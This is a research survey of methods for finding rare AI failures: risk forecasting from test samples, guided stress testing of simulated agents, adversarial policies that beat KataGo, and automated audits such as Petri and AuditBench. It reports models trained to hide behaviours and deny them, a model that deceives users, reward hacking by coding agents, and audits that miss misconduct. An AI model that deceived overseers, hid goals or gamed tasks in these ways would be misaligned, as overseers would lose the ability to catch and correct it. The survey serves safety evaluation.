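Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then use a larger $n$ to forecast the most dangerous query in deployment.

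Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. If these stand for the one-in-1,000 and one-in-100 queries, their scores are −2.22 and −2.63. A line through these two points has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.52$, though a real fit would use all ten. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, $\log n$ is 11.51, so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{11.51 - 19.52}{-5.68} \approx -1.41, \qquad p_n \approx 0.017$$

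The developer should therefore expect the most dangerous query to succeed about once in 60 tries. A test with one reply per query would almost certainly have shown no failures. For a million queries, the same line gives a probability of 6.5%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that another model wrote to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of replies. They compared each forecast with the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

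Extreme-value forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the settings for these topics, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

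If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked whether they contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, using 100,000 different system prompts, and the average error was 0.05 on the probability scale. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had passed 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

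None of these experiments covered billions of queries, the scale at which companies deploy models. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. More importantly, the test and deployment queries always came from the same distribution, usually because the same model had written them from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

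### Later tests of the shared distribution

Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer replies by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe and correcting for the alteration. Their estimates for 30% of a set of queries predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, split at random, so most requests had versions in both parts. The 70% that represented deployment was also only about 2.3 times as large as the 30% used for testing.

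In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance of answering the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. The highest elicitation probabilities in deployment could therefore be very different from those in the test if users phrase their requests differently, even when the topics are the same.

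Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real WildChat messages that the dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of 11 models, they fitted the line to random samples of 44 prompts and forecast the highest probability in larger samples. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the real value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

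The test and deployment prompts in that experiment came from the same distribution, so distribution shift did not cause the errors. Small samples probably contributed to them. With 5,000 test prompts and other risk measures, such as reply length and toxicity, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a test can miss a rare kind of query that the model responds to differently. In another experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, models had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, a line fitted to its results describes only how the model responds to milder prompts.

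The errors grew when the researchers deliberately broke the shared-distribution assumption by taking all the test prompts from the mildest family and all the deployment prompts from the others. The average squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error went from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

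Even a shift too small to notice can do this kind of damage. Suppose two in every million deployment queries use a new attack that always works, and the test distribution contains none. The total-variation distance between the distributions is only 0.000002, so a monitor's average error hardly changes. But a million deployment queries have an 86% chance of including the attack at least once. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a similar result for two other common measures of distance. A developer therefore can't trust the forecast just because test and deployment traffic look alike overall, since the forecast depends on the few most dangerous queries.

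A limit on how much more common dangerous queries become in deployment would help. If, for every high risk score, queries above that score are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast for $\rho n$ queries when the deployment will have $n$. In the example with 1,000 test queries, setting $\rho$ to 10 raises the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 from 1.7% to 6.5%. The forecast still has its ordinary errors, and the developer has to justify the choice of $\rho$. No finite $\rho$ is large enough to cover an attack that is absent from the test distribution.

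Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. An earlier version without a safeguard improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

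The training reduced the error by a similar factor when the test and deployment prompts came from different families. But the researchers had samples from both families to train on, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a shift nobody had foreseen.

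## Adversarial search for states that cause failure

Replay and extrapolation both rely on test queries that resemble ordinary use, most of which an agent handles well. An adversarial search instead tests the states that look most dangerous. It can find failures too rare for any practical replay, but its results must be corrected to estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

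A search needs a way to predict which states are dangerous. Fitting a predictor to the agent's own failures takes many failures, and a well-trained agent has few. In an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid robot had to stay on its feet. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so testing it for as many episodes as it had trained would produce only two or three falls.

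The researchers therefore used data from the robot's earlier versions, which fell more often. The training records already contained each starting pose, the version of the robot and the outcome. The researchers discarded the records from the beginning of training, when the robot fell very often, and fitted a network to the rest. This failure predictor estimates $f(s)$, the chance that a run from starting state $s$ ends in failure. Its inputs also include the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the robot's actions, so it can estimate the risk for the final version acting without noise.

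To find a failure, they drew 10,000 poses from the ordinary distribution of starting poses and ran the robot only from the one with the highest $f(s)$. They repeated this with new poses until the robot fell. Scoring a pose takes far less computation than running the robot. They did the same for a car in a racing simulator, with 1,000 track shapes at a time, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents of each kind:

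| Starting states | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that led to failures in training | 10,000 | found none |
| Those the predictor rates highest | 33 | 5 |

Across agents, the predictor reduced the search effort by a median factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for driving. Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the guided search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

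Replaying the cases where an agent failed during training is simpler, but it never made one of the humanoid agents fall. An agent can learn to handle those cases and still fail in others.

### From found failures to a failure rate

The researchers choose which states to test, so the share of tests that fail is no guide to ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for the choice by giving each failure a weight:

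$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often a starting state occurs in ordinary use, $q(s)$ is how often the tests use it, and $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the tests use a state 300 times as often as it really occurs, each failure there counts as 1/300 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true failure rate. This holds even with a poor predictor, as long as every state that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

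A good choice of $q$ makes the estimate vary less between repetitions. Its variance grows with the sum of $d(s)^2 f(s)/q(s)$ over all states, which is smallest when

$$q(s) \propto d(s)\sqrt{f(s)}$$

To follow this square-root rule, a tester draws a state from ordinary use, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(s)}$, and otherwise draws again.

Suppose one delivery run in 1,000 starts on a wet ramp, where the robot fails 25% of the time, and that elsewhere it fails once in a million runs. The true failure rate is about 0.025%. With a correct predictor, the tester keeps half the ramp starts ($\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$) and one in 1,000 of the others ($\sqrt{0.000001} = 0.001$), so about a third of the tests start on the ramp. In 3,000 tests, about 1,000 start there and 250 of those fail. Each failure counts for 0.001 divided by ⅓, or 0.003, so the estimate is

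$$\hat P = \frac{250 \times 0.003}{3000} = 0.025\%$$

With 3,000 random tests, there would be a 47% chance of seeing no failure at all.

If the tester sampled in proportion to $f(s)$ instead of its square root, 99.6% of the tests would start on the ramp. A single chance failure elsewhere would then count as about 250 failures and push the estimate above 8%. Under the square-root rule, the same failure would count as 1.5, and the estimate would rise only to 0.075%.

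The extra failures also help check a monitor. If the monitor misses 50 of the 250 ramp failures, its miss rate on the ramp is about 20%. Random tests would usually have produced at most one failure to check it on.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose another one in every 1,000 runs starts beside a glass door, where the robot also fails 25% of the time, but the predicted chance of failure is one in 100 million. The true failure rate is now 0.05%. The 3,000 tests have only about a 5% chance of including a glass-door failure. The estimate is half the true rate if they miss it, and about ten times too high if they include one.

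In the real experiments, Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. The humanoid needed 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones, and driving needed 750, compared with 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires a fair sample of every common kind of failure.

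The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Random tests recorded no falls for 36 of them and so gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided tests led to a version less than a third as likely to fall. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so just taking the latest version would have been a mistake.

### Whether weak and strong versions fail alike

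The predictor can misjudge how often the final agent fails overall, as long as it correctly estimates the relative risk of different states. Suppose a weak version of the agent falls 100 times as often as the strong one from every pose. The same poses are the most dangerous for both, and the weak version provides 100 times as many examples of falls. Multiplying every $f(s)$ by the same constant changes neither the ranking of states nor the mix of states that the square-root rule selects.

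This assumption seems to have held in both simulations. For the humanoid, the guided estimates agreed well with the failure rate in 20 million random episodes, which would be unlikely if the predictor had missed a large group of failures. A developer who uses guided search because random testing would take too many episodes can't make this comparison.

The assumption can fail, however. In the Frozen T-Maze, partly trained agents coped with the ice, but fully trained agents did not. A predictor fitted to data from the middle of training would rate the ice as fairly safe.

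Uesato and colleagues suggest running guided and random tests side by side as a safeguard, and relying on the random results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for random tests to find. Their search also draws every starting state from the ordinary distribution, so it covers rare states but not those caused by a later change or an attacker.

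### The likeliest path to a failure

Some failures depend on what happens during a run more than on where it starts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method in which a second agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally. With $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$ and $E$ for the set of failure states, it is

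$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_t} P(s_0,x_0,\dots,s_t,x_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of its steps' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the second agent can receive part of its reward at each step. Common disturbances incur a smaller penalty than rare ones. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds another penalty if the run ends without a failure. An optional term can distinguish among runs without failures, for example by rewarding a near miss. The simulator only has to provide the likelihood of each step and whether a failure occurred, so the method works without access to the simulator's code. Researchers have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and to driving.

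Suppose a car crashes after either a sensor dropout, which has a probability of one in 1,000, or three successive position errors, each with a probability of one in 20. The log-probability is −6.9 for the dropout and 3 × −3.0 = −9.0 for the three errors, so the search should settle on the dropout, which is a sensible fault to fix first. But if 100 different sequences of three errors each lead to a crash, their combined probability is 1.25%, more than 12 times that of the dropout. The most likely path can therefore account for only a small part of the total risk.

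The result also depends on the probabilities in the simulator. If the simulator assigns zero probability to a disturbance, the search can't find a failure that requires it.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers can also train an attacker to make an agent fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The attacker beat it even though KataGo learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to expose its weaknesses because its opponent is always as strong as it is.

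The researchers trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. They started it against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win, because a new program would almost always lose to the full KataGo, which makes learning hard.

The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a rule against passing early.

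The researchers then repeated the search against the protected KataGo and found a very different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 95.7% of games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays at a superhuman level. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

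KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before the capture. A monitor based on those estimates would have raised the alarm too late. HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks moments by the agent's own estimates, might have left out the moves that decided the game.

The Go experiments also give evidence about the assumption behind failure predictors. An attack that beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, and the attack that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. Training against a series of versions still worked, because the attacker could adapt at each stage. This suggests a failure predictor should learn from versions close to the final agent, as Uesato and colleagues did when they discarded data from the beginning of training.

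### How later Go defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working and lost all 50 games against one version from May 2023. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type was the cause. The search settings vary, so the figures in different rows are not strictly comparable:

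| Defence | Wins by earlier attacks | Wins by new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 81–90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

Nearly all the reliable new attacks used some form of ring. People can easily learn to defend against every form, but the defences the trained programs learned did not transfer well from one form to another. The researchers also found a new kind of attack without a ring, against a KataGo version from December 2023. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

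The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 search steps, but only 4% when the defender used eight times as many. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks was the slow part, with attackers using 18 times as much computation as defenders over the nine rounds.

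### Investigator agents for language models

A language model's possible inputs are far more varied than legal Go moves. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another produce a given reply. If $y$ is the reply, $x$ the prompt, $p_m$ the target model and $p_\theta$ the investigator, the training maximises

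$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_m(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

The first term is higher when the prompts make the reply more likely. The second rewards variety, and the third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, such as gibberish. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and fluency count.

The researchers first collected the target's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to work backwards from each reply to its prompt. They then had it write several prompts for the same reply and trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely to give that reply. After this training, some investigators relied on a single strategy. In further rounds, the researchers penalised prompts similar to those from earlier rounds, which led to new strategies.

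For behaviours without one exact reply, a separate model judged whether the reply matched a description. The investigators succeeded on 100% of a subset of AdvBench's harmful requests against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against Llama-3.3 70B.

A success rate like this doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues note that automated attacks of this kind show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. Estimating that likelihood by importance sampling would require $d(s)$, the probability that a real user sends a given prompt, which nobody knows for long prompts. The investigator's third term uses the probability the target model assigns to the text, which may not match how likely users are to write it.

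### Petri and other automated audits

Automated auditing tools search for failures by generating whole conversations with the target model. In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a situation to explore. It plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls, and tries to bring out a particular behaviour in the target model. A judge model then scores the transcript.

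Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 descriptions, each run with two auditors, for a total of 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models tested that January, and Grok 4 deceived users at an elevated rate. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the descriptions give a model a chance to misbehave.

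The same release made the tests harder to recognise, partly by hiding opportunities for misconduct among routine material. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that these models had often failed to notice the opportunity, so their better scores were not good evidence that they had become safer.

Anthropic has since added an option to Petri to run the target with the system prompt and software it uses in real deployments. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

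Scores for the same target can change greatly with the auditor's instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent gets around an impossible task with an unintended shortcut. They combined two auditors with two targets, ran each pair 20 times per condition, and had three judges score the results from 1 to 10.

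When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's work on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditor apparently gained more from the description of the test than from the target's record. Access to a real codebase lowered the average score for two pairs, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

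A different auditor can change the result even more. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a specially trained auditor that tests coding agents in live environments, where their actions are actually carried out. On the paper's scale for harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. The Petri score was still only 12.9 when Petri used ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model. A developer who ran only Petri could have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

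### What a found failure proves

One failure disproves the claim that an agent never fails in a certain way. The evidence is strongest when the state is clearly reachable and the outcome is beyond dispute. The Go attackers, for example, made only legal moves, and the rules decided who had won. In a Petri transcript, the auditor may have invented a tool result that the real tool could never return. The judge may also be wrong, since the three judges used by Slater and colleagues agreed only moderately. Somebody should therefore read the transcript and try to reproduce the failure with real tools.

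Developers can also use the failures that the search finds as labelled cases for testing a monitor. But the monitor's miss rate on those cases may differ from its miss rate in ordinary use, because the search finds some kinds of failure more easily than others. Importance weights can correct for this only if developers know how often each state occurs and the search has reached every important kind of failure.

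### What a failed search proves

If $n$ random tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate for the traffic they were sampled from. An adversarial search that finds no failures gives no such bound. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the same search finds a failure when one exists.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 56 models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models trained to be hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

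These rates imply that a failed search is weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the search never accuses a model without one. If the search finds 22.2% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.778}{0.1 \times 0.778 + 0.9} \approx 8.0\%$$

A search that finds 58% would lower it to 4.5%. The real figures could be worse, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, a behaviour added by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. They could also be better, because the investigator in that study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards.

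Some misses came from poor coverage of states. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write messages as the user, the model produced users who said they worked there. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

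Repeating a search helps less if every run misses the same things. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that found a model's hidden goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Four runs would be enough to reach 43% if they were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer.

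### Retraining a monitor on found failures

Retraining on the cases a search finds usually helps with those cases and close variants of them. In Go, retraining stopped the original attack but not new versions of it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a better result for language models. Training a model against an attacker that was also learning cut the success rates of three attack methods from 45–62% to 7–25%. The improvement was greatest for the two methods that write readable prompts, which the defence mainly targeted.

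The two results are compatible. The three methods adapt their prompts to the model under attack, but the Go attackers trained for a long time against the finished defence. Both experiments retrained the agent, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against instructions planted in material that an agent reads, by rewording the instructions until some get past the defence. Retraining a detector on these examples should help it recognise more varied wording, but the search can then be repeated against the retrained detector. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where the inputs to each tool call could come from, so they did not depend on recognising harmful text.

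A developer can check whether retraining helps with undiscovered failures by leaving one entire kind of known failure out of the training data and testing the monitor on it. A random split is much less informative, because close variants of the same failure end up in both the training and test sets. Similarly, a Go program tested in more games against an attacker it had already trained against would look almost unbeatable, but it could still lose most of its games to the next attacker.

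## Exploration policies and perturbations that reach unvisited states

An adversarial search looks for failures, so it reveals little about the many unvisited states where nothing goes badly wrong. Those states also matter to people who want to predict an agent's behaviour and to developers whose monitor flags everything unfamiliar. Other methods widen the set of states without aiming at failure. Some use a second policy to take the agent to new states, while others reset the simulator, generate artificial images or perturb good runs.

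### Critical-state summaries

The usual way to show people an agent is to pick informative moments from its own runs. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $t$ is a threshold. The left side is the reward that the agent expects to lose by acting at random instead of taking its best action. HIGHLIGHTS uses almost the same measure, with the worst action in place of the average one.

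The researchers ran two simulated drivers for 10,000 steps each and kept the 10% most critical states. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed some of the 60 participants the most critical state from each group. One driver had trained for longer and handled some traffic situations that the other did not, though their crash rates were close (one per 700 steps and one per 640). Participants who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse driver, but those who saw a one-minute run or randomly chosen states were not.

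The selection therefore helped, but it can include only states that the agent visited, and people may not notice what is missing. In another study, with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues created deliberately faulty summaries of a Pong player. Showing a wrong action lowered people's trust, but leaving out an important kind of state had no significant effect on it.

### Handing control to an exploration policy

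Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, take the agent off its usual path before they record it:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random point.
2. Hand control to an exploration policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Hand control back and let the agent finish the run.
4. Show people videos of what the agent does after it regains control.

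Placing the agent in a random state would be simpler, but many such states could be unreachable. The exploration policy uses only permitted actions, so the agent could end up in any state the policy finds.

Ideally, the exploration policy would reach each state as often as the agent will start there in deployment. The videos would then be a fair sample of the agent's future runs, provided the environment still responds to actions the same way. Nobody knows those frequencies in advance, so Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states equally. A developer who expects only small changes could aim for states within a certain distance of the usual path.

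The method is harder to apply to an agent with a memory, because the agent would resume with a record of steps it did not choose. For a language model, the explorer's messages would stay in the conversation and could influence everything that follows, much like the old model's replies in a deployment simulation.

The researchers explain which changes they expect the videos to help with:

| What changes after training | Should the videos help? |
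|---|---|
| The agent starts in a different reachable state | Yes, if the explorer gets there |
| The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached | Probably not |
| A wall disappears, but the agent's internal representation hardly changes | Yes, because the agent acts as if the wall were still there |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | Probably not |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Partly: people can predict what the agent does afterwards, but not the change itself |

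The experiment tested only the first row. All five rows also depend on the policy staying the same, so a developer would have to record new videos after retraining the agent.

The table leaves out changes in what the agent observes, which can matter a great deal. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), camera perturbations cut a robot policy's success rate on one set of tasks from 79% to 34%, and sensor noise cut it to 37%. Changing the object layout cut it only to 64%. An explorer that uses the old camera can't show people what the agent will do with a shifted one. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts a selection of experiments by the part of the system that changed, and none of them changed how the agent observes its surroundings.

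### What people learned from the videos

Frost and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld with four connected rooms. They trained an agent that started in the top-left room and then asked crowd workers about its behaviour from other starting points. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs, another saw runs that contained the agent's most critical states, and a third saw runs that continued from states the explorer had reached. The explorer was a hand-coded program that picked a reachable state at random and walked there, so the experiment did not test whether a learned explorer could do the same.

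In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and chose its real behaviour from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether an agent would reach its goal.

| Videos shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Explorer's states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

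The first result was statistically significant, but guessing would give 33.3%, and with ten people per group and about 100 answers, guessing could easily produce a score of 36.4%. The videos of explored states seem to have kept people from being misled without teaching them much about the agent.

The other two groups' scores are more striking because they are far below chance. One of the two false videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and people who had repeatedly watched the agent succeed from its usual room probably chose that one. Ordinary traces had made them confident in a false expectation, which is the simplest form of the coverage gap.

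The second task had 17 to 21 people per group, and the differences between groups were not significant. The scores were also low for such a simple question. Each of the two agents succeeded from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, a participant who answered "failure" every time would have scored about 75%, more than any group did.

The participants had little time and probably little experience with such agents. Frost and colleagues noticed that many assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. Developers who know the agent might learn more from the same videos, but the study did not include any.

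### Why nobody can cover every state

Equal coverage was possible because the gridworld was tiny. The arcade game Amidar, which Witty and colleagues used, has 88 line segments, each either filled or unfilled. That makes $2^{88}$ patterns, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, before counting the positions of the player and the five enemies. A simulator that tested a billion patterns a second would take about 10 billion years to try them all. If only one pattern in a million were reachable, testing the reachable ones would still take about 10,000 years.

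The problem is worse for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token messages, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so even a small uniform sample would be useless.

A developer can instead cover every combination of a few features. The 88 segments form 3,828 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of filled and unfilled, which makes 15,312 combinations. A random pattern misses any given combination with a probability of ¾. The chance that 50 random patterns miss at least one of the 15,312 is therefore at most

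$$15{,}312 \times 0.75^{50} \approx 0.009$$

So 50 tests would almost certainly include a case of any failure that depends on just two segments. Some real failure conditions are about that simple. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants had to find what triggered a change in a simulated driver's behaviour. In one example, the driver went out of control when it was in lane 2 and above another car.

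The approach rarely finds failures that depend on many conditions. A failure that needs 20 particular segments to be filled would appear in about one random pattern in a million. The developer also has to list the features first, which is easy for a board of line segments but hard for a conversation.

### Other sources of unvisited states

A surrogate needs to learn the agent's action in each new state, while a failure monitor needs to know how the run turned out. Some sources of states can provide only one of these:

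| Source | Reachable and realistic? | What supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's or another agent's run | Yes | Running the agent from that point |
| A direct reset of the simulator | Not always reachable | Running the agent from that point |
| A generated image | Sometimes neither | The agent's response supplies an action, but nothing supplies an outcome |
| Noise added to a good run | Yes, and close to the usual path | The expert, who corrects for the noise |
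| A scripted error | Mostly, if a simulator carries it out | A success checker, or the script itself |

Witty and colleagues tested Amidar agents by having them take over games from human players and from differently trained agents, 100 to 900 steps in. In other tests, they made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions first. They also reset the game directly, for example by moving the player, removing enemies or filling segments. Resets are better for finding a cause because they can change one thing at a time, while a state from another player's game may differ from the agent's usual states in many ways.

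The agent did badly in most of these tests, and worst when the researchers moved the player or filled segments. It often stood still until an enemy caught it. Agents trained on those states from the start earned 90% and 77% of the normal reward, so the states were not much harder to play. The agent also consistently overestimated its future reward in unfamiliar states, although its estimates in normal play were about right on average. Critical-state summaries depend on such estimates, so adding new states to the pool might not be enough to make the summaries reliable in those states.

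When each training game began with 50 random actions, which gave the agent more varied experience, it scored almost twice as much after taking over from people and after resets. One explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that training on extra reachable states works like data augmentation. It breaks accidental links, such as one between the background colour and the best action, and this can help even in unreachable states. The same should apply to a surrogate or monitor trained on the extra states, but these experiments trained only agents.

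### Images from a generative model

A generative model can produce a new state as an image, without a simulator. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained one on 10,000 frames from an agent's play, in which 10% of actions were random. The model compresses each frame to 100 numbers and rebuilds it from them. They then adjusted the numbers until the image met a chosen target, such as a state for which the agent's predicted reward is very low.

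In one test, an agent driving a simulated car had trained only among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The images with the lowest expected reward showed other cars and traffic lights, but none showed a person about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they put it among distracted pedestrians in the simulator, it ran them over.

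The simulator test was necessary because the missing images had another possible explanation. The model had learned from frames in which people rarely stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to generate such a scene. Rupprecht and colleagues show that the model can produce new images, since 73% of its images differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But those images may only rearrange familiar objects.

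The images can also lose details that the agent uses. When an agent played from rebuilt frames instead of real ones, its score in Pong stayed the same, but its score in Q\*bert fell from 64 to 31.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, start from a real frame and look for a small change that would make the agent act differently. Thirty people rated the resulting Space Invaders images at 4.00 out of 6 for realism, compared with 4.97 for real frames. Some images for other games were impossible, such as one from Seaquest that showed two player submarines when the game has only one. Saulières shows another image made with this method, in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

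Even so, the generated images helped people find a flaw. Participants had to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see its own ship but scored about as well. Two groups of 30 watched videos of both agents before seeing any explanation. One group then saw the generated images, while the other saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded frames as the closest matches in which the agent had acted differently.

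| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it afterwards | Named the flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two methods is large. Every recorded frame was realistic, but even among 25 million of them, there was often none close to the frame in question. The nearest match might have extra aliens or come from a newly restarted game, and people could not tell which difference mattered.

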